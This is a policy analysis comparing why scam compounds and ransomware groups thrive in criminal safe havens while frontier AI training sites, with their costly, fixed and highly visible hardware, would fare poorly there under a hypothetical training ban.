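# Why criminal safe havens suit scams and ransomware better than frontier AI training

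## What a safe haven offers and what AI work needs

A safe haven is a territory whose authorities knowingly let a criminal group operate, whether for payment, for political advantage or because they lack the will to stop it. Two industries of the 2020s, online scams and ransomware, depend heavily on safe havens. Scam compounds are guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, commit online fraud. Ransomware groups break into the computers of companies and hospitals, lock or steal the data, and demand money for it. Both industries have outlasted years of foreign pressure. If governments banned training the most advanced AI models, someone might try to do it in the same places, which raises the question of whether those places are suitable for AI training.

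The term "safe haven" often has a wider sense. Lamb (2019), in *Ungoverned Areas and Threats from Safe Havens*, a study for the US Department of Defense, applied it to any place or situation that gives violent or criminal groups refuge from the people trying to stop them. That would include a suburb where the police haven't noticed the group. The narrower sense is more useful here because an official who knows what a group is doing has leverage over it, and can charge for silence, raise the price, or change sides. Lamb also found that how much government a place has matters less than how that government behaves. A haven need not be lawless, since some tightly run states deliberately let certain groups operate freely.

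### Militias, captured officials and indifferent states

In Myanmar's Kayin State, along the Thai border, the host is a militia. Myanmar Witness, a project that documents abuses using satellite images and online footage, traces the Shwe Kokko compound to a 2017 deal between Saw Chit Thu, leader of the Karen National Army, and a Chinese business partner. The project also implicates the Border Guard Force, which dominates security on that part of the border.

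Elsewhere the host is a town or provincial government whose police and officials take a share of the trade they are supposed to suppress. The national government may or may not know. In Cambodia the protection seems to come from higher levels of government. The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) described multiple crackdowns but hardly any arrests of the powerful, well-connected people whom the United States has linked to the fraud.

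Russia is the standard example of a national government that ignores crime as long as the victims are foreign, though its relationship with criminal groups has become closer than that. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by the cybercrime-tracking company Recorded Future, describes a move from passive tolerance to active management. In leaked chats, senior members of the linked ransomware groups Conti and Trickbot discussed their dealings with Russian intelligence, though Recorded Future treats such material as indicative rather than as proof. Other governments may do the same. *The fifth wave* (Williams, 2024), a forecast of organised crime in 2040, predicts that authoritarian states will shelter criminal groups as part of geopolitical competition. *Prisoners dilemma* (2026), by the organised crime research network GI-TOC, describes crime as already a recognised tool of state power.

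A state is the most capable host because it has power stations and engineers that no militia can match. But a government that bought the chips, supplied the power and staffed the site would be running a national AI programme. That would have little to do with tolerating criminals, so it is at the limit of this report's scope.

### Shelter for people, machines and money

A haven can shelter a group's people, money or machines, and a group with shelter for one may lack it for the others. People need police who will not arrest them and courts that will not extradite them. To shelter its money, a group needs a bank, exchange or casino that accepts the proceeds without asking where they came from. Bulletproof hosting providers shelter machines by renting out servers and ignoring complaints and police requests. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the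 UK and allies* (2025) gives the example of Media Land, a Russia-based provider whose customers included the ransomware groups LockBit, Evil Corp and BlackBasta.

Ransomware groups keep their people and their machines in different places. CyberPeace Institute's *Ransomware Follow the Threat Actor* (2025) looked for links between 290 ransomware actors and specific countries. It had enough evidence to assess 168 of the actors, and most of the links were to a few jurisdictions. A small, separate sample of the infrastructure behind 24 actors was spread over 60 countries.

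Host governments can also withdraw one kind of protection while keeping another. Russian authorities have acted against the laundering services Cryptex and UAPS and against executives linked to the hosting company Aeza. But Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four Trickbot members whom Germany had placed on the EU's most-wanted list, including the group's alleged leader. A ransomware crew can survive losing its servers because it depends mainly on its people and can rent servers elsewhere. An AI training project has much of its money invested in machines, which Russia, at least, has been more willing to stop protecting than people.

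Every host offers tolerance, but it may not have chips, electricity or skilled staff to offer. Lamb lists personnel, funds, and communication and transport infrastructure among the things that make a haven practical to use, and a group has to find these locally or bring them in. Even the scam compounds, which need little, have relied on a neighbouring country. Thailand cut the power supply to compounds across its border, and in March 2026 Thai authorities found internet cables running through pipes under the Moei River towards a compound called Huanya Park, as Myanmar Witness reports.

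Tolerance can also end. Cambodia began a crackdown in July 2025 after years of international pressure. Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026) gives the government's count up to October 2026, which also includes more than $300 million frozen in bank accounts. CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026) notes that officials have not published a full list of the raided sites. Le's *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (2026) reports that operators have meanwhile regrouped in other countries.

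Myanmar's military government announced in July 2026 that it had demolished 69 scam buildings around Shwe Kokko. Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* reports that residents dismissed this as theatre meant to protect the business. They may well be right, but even a demolition done for show destroys a building. A scam boss with a few days' warning can leave with the staff and phones, whereas the owner of a data centre cannot relocate like that.

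### What training and running a model involve

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very long list of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between small processing units arranged in layers. Training finds good values for the weights. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

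Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, processors built for such calculations. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, for example on medical images, and usually needs far fewer resources. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question.

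Engineers measure AI computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, while inference takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each token the model reads or writes. The example here assumes a model with 100 billion weights and a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 in practice. Analysts often count capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one such chip.

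| Activity | Tokens | Total FLOP | Time for one H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | about 475 years |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | about 4 hours |
| One long answer | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | half a second |

The times are idealised because a model this size would not fit in a single chip's memory, so an operator would need at least one server with several chips. The proportions still hold. To finish the pretraining in a month, a developer would need about 5,700 chips. The example is modest, with training compute close to the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. At two bytes each, the finished weights take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

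The chips used in pretraining must also keep exchanging results as they work together on one model, so developers usually put them in one large data centre to avoid communication delays. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulation on AI's physical hardware. A few companies dominate key steps in making that hardware, and a government can keep particular users from getting it. By contrast, data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone.

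There are two qualifications. Methods for spreading a training run over several sites have improved, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many projects now depend less on large central facilities. Also, a single answer takes little computing, but Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI computing goes to inference, because popular services answer so many people. A gang using a model for its own purposes needs a few servers, whereas a gang selling answers to millions of customers would need a data centre too.

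### Why a ban raises the question

A developer would have no reason to put a data centre in a militia's territory unless large training runs became illegal in most of the world. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would prohibit runs above a set number of FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. On this reasoning, the territory with the weakest enforcement limits how well a ban on large training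 runs can work.

The draft names two main threats: countries that stay outside the agreement, and secret state-backed projects in countries that have joined. A criminal haven fits neither description well, because the national government may have signed the agreement, perhaps in good faith, while the militia leader or provincial police chief who controls the area has made no commitment.

No such ban exists, and Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for one was missing. But Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

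### The argument in four premises

"Frontier training" here means training at or near the largest scale in use at the time.

1. A haven's protection is local and revocable. It covers the ground that the host controls and lasts as long as the bargain does.
2. Scam and ransomware groups tolerate this because their assets are cheap and movable.
3. Frontier training needs scarce inputs, above all AI chips, electricity and specialist engineers, and fixes them to one site for years.
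4. Such assets lose most of their value to their owner when protection ends.

Therefore havens suit frontier training poorly.

The premises are not equally well supported. Cambodia and Russia both support the first, but a host that can revoke protection may not do so for a long time. The important figure for an investor is the withdrawal risk, the yearly chance that protection ends or the host seizes the business. That risk may have been fairly low at Shwe Kokko. The deal behind it dates from 2017, and residents were still reporting scam operations in the area in July 2026. That period is much longer than any training run.

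The fourth premise is probably the easiest to dispute. Much of the spending on a training site is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot recover by selling or moving what it bought. A grid connection or a cooling plant, for example, is worth little anywhere else. But chips are compact and valuable, and an owner with enough warning could load some of them onto lorries. Once a training run finishes, the owner can also copy the model's weights out of the country in an afternoon, and losing the site after that hurts much less. The dangerous period therefore runs from the first investment to the end of the run, and a group that wanted one model badly enough might accept that risk.

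A companion claim, so far only a hypothesis, is that havens suit work on existing models better than they suit frontier training. A group that fine-tunes or runs a model someone else has trained needs only a file and a modest amount of hardware, so its assets look much more like those of a ransomware crew. Such work is also harder to control. Developers cannot recall open weights once released, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that these models become difficult to trace as versions spread. But if a few servers are enough, the group could rent a room in an ordinary city without paying a militia, so the hypothesis matters only if a haven provides something the room does not.

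## Why scam and ransomware groups can relocate

Scam and ransomware groups can tolerate protection that may be withdrawn because their assets are cheap and movable. Even the largest scam compounds, which can't be moved, mostly rent space to the groups that run the scams, and what those groups own is fairly easy to carry. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) described one such complex at O'Smach in Cambodia, where 10,000 people worked on about 197 acres. KK Park, in Myanmar's Kayin State, had 635 buildings, some at least ten storeys high, according to Asia News Network.

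### What a scam group pays for

*The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) traces who pays whom in scam operations in Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines. Most groups rent rooms, floors or whole buildings, and their landlords include senior business and political figures. Local companies supply water, electricity and internet, and cooks and cleaners come from the surrounding area. Some groups pay soldiers, police or militias for guards and armed escorts.

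Groups get workers by paying recruiters or traffickers a fee per person, or by buying people from other compounds. VOD, a Cambodian news outlet, found 125 online posts that appeared to offer trafficked people for sale, some for about $2,000, though some of those people may have agreed to go. Many workers receive little or no basic pay, and compounds overcharge them for food and medicine until they are in debt. Others are closer to ordinary employees. DVB reported that compounds at Shwe Kokko advertised jobs to Myanmar citizens at 30,000 to 40,000 baht a month, or roughly $820 to $1,090.

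A scam operation's equipment is mostly phones, computers and Wi-Fi gear, plus satellite terminals where there is no reliable cable. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, told Le that starting a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000, which is under $270 a person. Second-hand shops sell the phones and computers, and Chinese businesses on Telegram sell scripts, databases and money-laundering services.

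Protection can cost far more. Jason Tower, then at the US Institute of Peace, estimated that compounds under Myanmar's Border Guard Force took in $3.8 billion a year, and that the militia might receive over $700 million of it. Those figures, reported in OCCRP's *Myanmar Militia Group at Center of Cyber-scam Network, Activists Say*, put the militia's share at about 18%. Tower also told DVB that the militia officially held shares in the companies managing the scams. Paying a share of the takings suits a group that may have to leave, because the payments stop when the business does. Amerhauser and Thill also mention donations that secure permits or access to land before a compound opens. A group that leaves can't get those back.

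| Item | How the group gets it | What happens when the group leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Usually rents them | The landlord keeps them |
| Guards and official protection | Pays a militia, police or officials | The group needs a new protector |
| Workers | Hires, buys or traffics them | Some travel with the bosses; others escape or end up stranded |
| Phones, computers, satellite terminals | Buys them, often second-hand | They fit in a van, or the group buys more |
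| Scripts, databases, online accounts | Buys them online or builds them | Someone copies the files or logs in elsewhere |
| Permits and access to land | Pays officials in advance | The group loses the money |

The income is large by comparison, though estimates vary and often measure different things. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated in 2025 that hundreds of large scam centres made just under $40 billion a year in profit, as Fortune reported. The US Institute of Peace put worldwide thefts by Southeast Asian syndicates at $64 billion, a figure that Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* calls conservative. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, gives a workforce of at least 300,000. CSIS's *Cyber Scamming Goes Global* includes an older estimate of more than 220,000 trafficking victims in Myanmar and Cambodia alone.

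Some higher figures cover much more than the compounds. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports UNODC's estimate that scams caused $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in losses in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. That estimate measures victims' losses, not the compounds' income. The $1 trillion a year in GI-TOC's *New report shows how scam centres have become a global phenomenon* (2026) is a worldwide total.

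Dividing $40 billion by 300,000 workers gives about $133,000 per worker per year, or $365 a day. At that rate, a group earns back a $2,000 payment for a worker within a week. Both inputs are rough, but even at a tenth of this income, it would take about two months. A group can therefore lose most of its equipment and many of its workers every year and still make money.

### The raids on KK Park and Shwe Kokko

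Myanmar's authorities raided compounds in early 2025 under Chinese pressure, and over 7,000 workers got out. In March the Border Guard Force showed journalists around scam buildings in Shwe Kokko that it had taken over and intended to put to other uses, according to Nation Thailand's *Nation TV gets a first-hand view of the call-centre hideout in Myawaddy* (2025). The industry around the town of Myawaddy still kept growing. Using satellite analysis, the non-profit C4ADS found building work that year at 14 of 21 known compounds there, including KK Park, according to Kinetz's *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (2025).

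A bigger operation followed in October, and many of its targets seem to have known about it in advance. Xu Peng, who has done fieldwork on Myanmar's borders since 2018, wrote for XCEPT, a research programme on cross-border conflict, that recruiters, militias and complicit officials often hear of crackdowns well beforehand. Before the raids, militias that protected the groups reportedly escorted Chinese scam workers from KK Park and Shwe Kokko to Yangon and Mandalay, charging substantial fees for safe passage.

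State media announced the raid on KK Park on 20 October 2025. Three days later, a few hundred people reportedly left it for a compound three kilometres away, which Myanmar Witness' *Scam Compounds in Myanmar* (2026) identifies as probably Huanya Park. A Filipina worker told Kinetz that her company had moved dozens of staff, computers and Wi-Fi equipment to Huanya to restart a gold investment scam quickly. Another worker said that the company running KK Park had already rented a building in Myawaddy, according to Scherling's *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (2026).

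Most of KK Park's workforce was unaccounted for. The compound had held up to 25,000 scammers, according to *Scam centres growing 'exponentially' despite Myanmar crackdown* (Hogan, Fankhauser and Fell, 2026), but the Thai military counted only about 1,500 leaving through official channels. A woman trapped in the nearby Apollo compound told Kinetz that more than 200 African workers went there. Another hundred or so stayed at a different compound for a week before moving on.

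The buildings stayed behind, and accounts of their condition conflict. Officials said that they had demolished 413 by 13 December and would clear the other 222. An independent analysis of the first wave of demolition found 31 structures flattened and at least 78 partly damaged, and satellite images from 4 December showed most of the compound wholly or partly intact. Either demolition sped up greatly in the following nine days, or the official count includes buildings that are still standing. Even so, Eric Heintz of the International Justice Mission, who reviewed the images, thought that nobody could restart there at the previous scale.

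The raid on nearby Shunda Park suggests that a group's ability to relocate depends heavily on being warned. On 21 November the Karen National Union, a rebel group opposed to Myanmar's military, stormed the site, which was in the territory of a pro-government militia. The rebels found about 3,000 people inside. They gave phones, bank cards and computers to the Thai authorities, and American investigators used the evidence to help build a case against two alleged ringleaders. Thai police later arrested both men, who were allegedly travelling from Cambodia back to Myanmar. The attackers had no stake in protecting Shunda, and the group running it lost its site, much of its workforce and its records at once.

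Cambodia was an obvious destination for groups leaving Kayin State. One KK Park worker overheard a boss discussing a move there, and a recruiter on Telegram offered to arrange transport from Myanmar to Phnom Penh. On 5 January 2026 Thailand's Anti-Online Fraud Center confirmed that a compound had been found at Malai, about 50 kilometres from the Cambodian border town of Poipet. The Thaiger's *New fraud center compound found in Cambodia, 50 km from Poipet* (2026) describes a two-storey site, still expanding, with separate working and living areas. Thai police linked it to the closure of KK Park and Shwe Kokko. They seem to have inferred this from the timing and the wider pattern, since the article names no group that moved from either place to Malai.

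### Cambodia's crackdown and the move to smaller sites

Any group that did move to Cambodia had little time to settle. In January 2026 the government promised to eradicate the scam industry by April. *Southeast Asia's whack-a-mole scam economy* (Franceschini, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes many operations closing to wait out the campaign, either releasing their staff or moving them elsewhere. Some bosses fled, and workers walked out through open gates. Thousands of people were stranded without money or documents. Groups that treat workers as replaceable can leave quickly because they don't have to take everyone with them.

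Amnesty International identified 86 compounds operating in Cambodia in April, up from 53 a year earlier, according to South China Morning Post's *Cambodia's 'performative' crackdowns fail to stop scam centres* (2026). By late August the government claimed that none remained. ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) quotes Mark Taylor, an anti-trafficking consultant, as saying there were credible signs that significant operations continued. But the Blue Dragon Children's Foundation, which helps trafficking victims, had seen a drastic fall in calls for help. The government's crackdown probably closed many large sites without ending the business.

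The official figures are hard to use. The government reported 624 raided sites by 20 August and, according to Xinhua, action against 972 locations by the end of October. Yet Lowy Institute (2026) gives 2,709 raids for just two weeks in February. The reported number of foreigners sent home fell from 58,266 in the August statement to 23,760 in November's, though the August total may have included people whom the later one left out. The number of suspects in pre-trial detention rose from 3,477 to 5,032, and the authorities revoked 18 casino licences.

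Meanwhile, smaller operations appeared elsewhere. In October 2026 police in Vietnam's Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners over romance scams run from a hotel that the group had rented since June. Le reports that the group's equipment and data had come from Cambodia. Police put its takings at nearly $2 million. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026. The Lowy Institute notes that Sri Lanka's hotels, good internet and easy tourist visas suit small groups, which can scatter when they expect a raid.

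The newer sites in Myanmar are often deeper inland. Tower told Hogan and colleagues about jungle operations with temporary structures, portable perimeter walls, generators and satellite internet, which a group can set up and dismantle quickly. Nathan Ruser, who tracks compounds by satellite for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said that remote sites rely more on trafficking victims and that torture is more common there.

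All this supports the claim that scam groups can move. Relocation could look easier than it is, though, because journalists and police find the groups that restart and may find no trace of those that break up for good. The hotel cases suggest that a small crew can operate for months without much protection, but Franceschini and colleagues argue that the industry as a whole still needs stability and powerful protectors. A compound that holds thousands of people by force can hardly stay secret, so its operators depend on a haven far more than a crew of 50 in a hotel does.

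### Who loses the buildings

Someone still had to pay for the towers at KK Park and Shwe Kokko. The Border Guard Force, a militia, set up a joint venture with the businessman She Zhijiang to develop Shwe Kokko, according to BenarNews' *Myanmar border militia emerges as nexus in regional scam network*. A senior official of a local ethnic force told Asia News Network that the militia has also lent land to scam groups around Myawaddy. In these cases the protector, or its business partner, has a direct interest in the property.

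The Star's *Cambodian casino empire tied to border scam compound* (2026) reports that the Royal Hill casino in O'Smach leased three buildings to a Chinese tenant for two years from March 2024, at $200,000 a month. A similarly sized building in a wealthy part of Phnom Penh was on offer for an eighth of that. Thai officials estimated that about 3,000 people lived or worked in the fenced area. If only 1,000 of them were in the leased buildings, the rent would have been $200 a month per person, or about 2% of the average income per worker estimated above.

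The lease doesn't include the construction cost, but the high rent implies that the landlord could recover it quickly. If a building in Phnom Penh would take 10 to 20 years to pay off at ordinary rent, it would take 15 to 30 months at eight times that rent. Cheap land in a remote border town would shorten this period, and bribes or empty months would lengthen it.

Thai forces bombed the Royal Hill site during border fighting in December 2025 and later occupied it. If the lease ran from its signing, the tenant had about three months left on it. The tenant would also have lost the fittings, including soundproof booths and rooms mocked up as foreign police stations. Its landlord, the casino, lost control of the buildings. Landlords in Shwe Kokko have suffered less. After three online businesses closed, room rents fell from 7,000 to 3,000 baht and rooms still stood empty, a resident said in BNI's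 *Shwe Kokko Experiences Drop in Tenants Following Closure of Online Scam Operations*.

The objection is therefore partly right, because havens do attract expensive fixed investment, at least in simple buildings that can pay for themselves in a few years and belong to people close to the protector. The scam groups avoid most of the risk of that investment by renting. Their move to hotels and jungle camps also suggests that large compounds were profitable but not necessary.

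### What Conti and Black Basta had to lose

Ransomware groups need even less space. Internal chats leaked in 2022 exposed the finances of Conti, one of the largest groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year* reports that the security company BreachQuest used the records to estimate Conti's spending on salaries, tools and professional services at about $6 million from January 2021 to February 2022. That is around $430,000 a month.

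The ransomware group Conti spent much of its money on staff. Krebs on Security (2022) found that Conti had 87 salaried employees at the end of July 2021 and paid most of its staff $1,000 to $2,000 a month in bitcoin. Its equipment bills were tiny by comparison. In March 2021, an employee had to ask for more money because the fund for servers, software licences and web domains was $1,240 short.

BreachQuest's estimate covers only Conti's spending, but the ransoms paid to an earlier operation, Ryuk, are a rough guide to its income. Researchers have long regarded Conti as a new name for Ryuk, which the FBI says received more than $61 million in ransoms in its first year. If Conti earned a similar amount, it took in about ten times what it spent. The figures come from different years, and it is unclear from the logs how far the two operations overlapped.

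Chats leaked in 2025 from another group, Black Basta, show a similar business that contracted out more of its work. Garrett Carstens of the security company Intel 471 writes in CyberScoop's *How ransomware syndicates weaponize corporate-style organization* that Black Basta hired outside malware services, phone operators and spammers. It attacked 520 victims and collected at least $107 million before shutting down in 2025, an average of about $206,000 per victim, including any who refused to pay.

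A group that loses a rented server loses little equipment, but it may also lose data and control of the computers it has infected. Conti lost control of many infected computers because its staff repeatedly forgot to pay for servers and domains, but it remained one of the most active ransomware groups.

Staff were replaceable too. They worked through online chat, and managers advertised for replacements on criminal forums. More than once, Conti dismissed many employees after a security breach and then recruited again. But replacing servers and junior staff is easier than moving a group's leaders to another country. If Russia stopped protecting those leaders, they would have to find another government willing to shelter them.

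Scam and ransomware groups risk losing more through the seizure of their profits than of their equipment. Cryptocurrency can cross a border in minutes, yet in October 2025 the US government seized more than $14 billion of it from Cambodia's Prince Group, a conglomerate whose chairman is accused of running scam operations. Police could not recover anything close to that by confiscating phones and rented servers.

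## The cost, construction time and visibility of a frontier training site

The largest AI data centres each hold tens of billions of dollars' worth of buildings and equipment at one address, whereas scam and ransomware groups own little that they can't carry or replace. Frontier developers usually spread their computing over several such sites, and many rent rather than own them. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tracks 99 AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. In late November 2026 these were the five largest by power:

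| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | Approximate capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | $47 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | $39 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31 billion |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | $24 billion |

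IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to that. The costs all use the same rate, about $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), so they show the scale rather than what each owner paid. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity because its chips do less work per watt.

These sites are larger than a single training run requires. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that owners divide them among several jobs and customers. For example, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2.

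The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and its power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If computing capacity keeps growing at that rate, a developer who spent two years copying Colossus 2 would open a site with about a tenth of the leader's capacity. But an effective ban would stop legal developers from building larger sites, and an illegal site of today's size might then stay at the frontier for years.

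### Capital and yearly cost

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with about $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings, land, electrical equipment and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a newer figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for everything else. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit. IT power includes other computing equipment besides the AI servers, and Epoch AI takes it to be 1.14 times server power, so $44 billion per gigawatt of server power equals about $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

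For comparison, one gigawatt site would cost nearly as much as the UN's estimate of a year's profit for hundreds of large scam centres.

To compare that outlay with running costs, analysts convert it into a yearly amount. The method resembles a mortgage: they work out the equal yearly payment that would repay the money, with interest, over the life of the equipment. If K is the capital, r the yearly cost of finance and n the life in years, the payment is

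K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The term multiplying K is the capital recovery factor. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which wear out more slowly. These values are consistent with, for example, a 10% finance cost, servers that last five to six years, and buildings that last about 15 years.

Epoch AI's total for a one-gigawatt site run by a large American cloud company is about $8.5 billion a year. Its published inputs give roughly this breakdown:

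| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | $26 billion × 0.24 | $6.2 billion | 73% |
| Buildings, land and utility works | $12 billion × 0.13 | $1.6 billion | 18% |
| Electricity | 7.1 billion kWh × 8.34 cents | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Staff, maintenance, tax and water | What remains | $0.1 billion | about 1% |

The last row comes from subtracting rounded numbers, so the true share could be several times larger, though it would still be small. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the investment research firm Bernstein calls labour costs negligible and estimates electricity at about $1.3 billion a year, assuming a higher electricity price and constant full use.

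In 14 months, the ransomware group Conti spent enough to cover this site's costs for roughly six hours. Conti's spending was mostly wages, which it could stop paying at any time, whereas more than 90% of the data centre's yearly cost repays money the owner has already spent.

Epoch AI's yearly total depends heavily on how long the servers stay useful. It rises to about $13 billion if they last three years instead of five or six, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. An owner who loses the site early is in a similar position to one whose servers wear out early.

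### Why speed matters more than cheap land or low taxes

The free land, low wages and tax exemptions that a haven might offer would save a developer surprisingly little. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data centre over a twelve-year life in ten countries. They describe that size as large but no longer enough for frontier training. In the United States, such a site would be worth about $10 billion over its life, and each year of delay would cost the owner about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million.

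Delay is expensive mainly because of lost income. At current prices, a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A developer secretly training a forbidden model might have no such income to lose, and with its rivals shut down it would be under less pressure to hurry. But a slow project would give foreign governments more time to find the site and the host more time to change its mind. The $550 million figure therefore doesn't apply directly to a secret project, although speed would still be valuable.

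Local conditions have little effect on the cost of a site because computing hardware, the largest expense, costs about the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that hardware makes up about 80% of capital spending, somewhat more than Epoch AI's two-thirds. Cheap labor and land can reduce only the remainder. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes construction costs of about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. On a gigawatt site, that difference would save $4 billion upfront, or about $500 million a year using Epoch AI's factor for annualizing building costs. Even with China's enormous construction industry, the saving is only 6% of the total yearly cost.

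GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that a 100-megawatt site would cost about the same overall in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. GovAI considered its figures provisional because nobody had yet built a site that large in the UAE.

Low taxes are an even weaker attraction because American states already compete to offer them. Epoch AI's model assumes no sales tax, since most states exempt data centre equipment. In a haven, the owner may also pay more for protection than it would pay in tax elsewhere. The militia that protected scam compounds on the Thai border reportedly received about 18% of their takings. The same share of a 100-megawatt site's income would be about $430 million a year, so one year's payment would exceed the value of the American tax incentives over the site's whole life.

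### How long construction takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major operator needs about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States to get from project approval to running chips. Their UAE figure leaves out the effects of the 2026 war with Iran. Their estimates for most of the other countries they studied are two to three years, and for Germany 42 months. All of these figures exclude the time spent beforehand on finding land and getting permission to use it.

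Determined companies can build much faster. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land beside an existing building on 28 February 2025. The site had its first 110,000 chips that October, less than eight months later, and was at 946 megawatts by mid-June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. To get power quickly, the owner installed gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. An earlier site, Colossus 1, reportedly took 122 days to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

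A haven could waive permits overnight, removing one common cause of delay. But the UAE gains much of its speed by ordering state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, and a militia has no utility to command. The American projects drew on an existing industry of contractors and equipment suppliers, and about 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025. A haven would have to bring in most of those workers and machines, perhaps under sanctions, so it probably could not finish in eight months, and even two years seems optimistic.

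The owner has some protection during construction because the chips, the most expensive part, usually arrive near the end. A host that turns hostile halfway through can seize only the buildings and electrical equipment. Once the chips are in place, moving them is a major operation. By June 2026 Colossus 2 had roughly 440,000 processors. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72, so the site would have filled about 6,100 racks. At ten racks to a lorry, the owner would need some 600 lorries to move them.

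### How outsiders find a site

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide because its cooling equipment has to release so much heat into the open air. One standard AI rack uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI's analysts look for rows of fans or cooling towers beside a building or on its roof, a line of backup generators, and a substation, where high-voltage power enters the site. Warehouses and factories may have one of these features, but rarely all three on the same scale.

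Analysts often start with a news report or company announcement that names a county. They then look through free satellite images for newly cleared land and buy sharper images of likely sites. In Madison County, Mississippi, they identified an Amazon site by comparing its buildings with the company's buildings in Indiana. Low-resolution images arrive roughly every three days, weather permitting, so anyone watching the area will probably notice a large clearing soon.

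Analysts can use the same pictures to estimate how much computing a site can support. They count the cooling units, measure their fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat the units can remove. A Google building in Omaha had seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit document. Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

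In the United States, public records provide much of the detail. Backup diesel generators usually need an air quality permit, and the application may list their number and size and sometimes the layout of the buildings. Havens are unlikely to publish similar records, but analysts have also measured sites in much less open countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion, using satellite images, company statements and information about chip supply.

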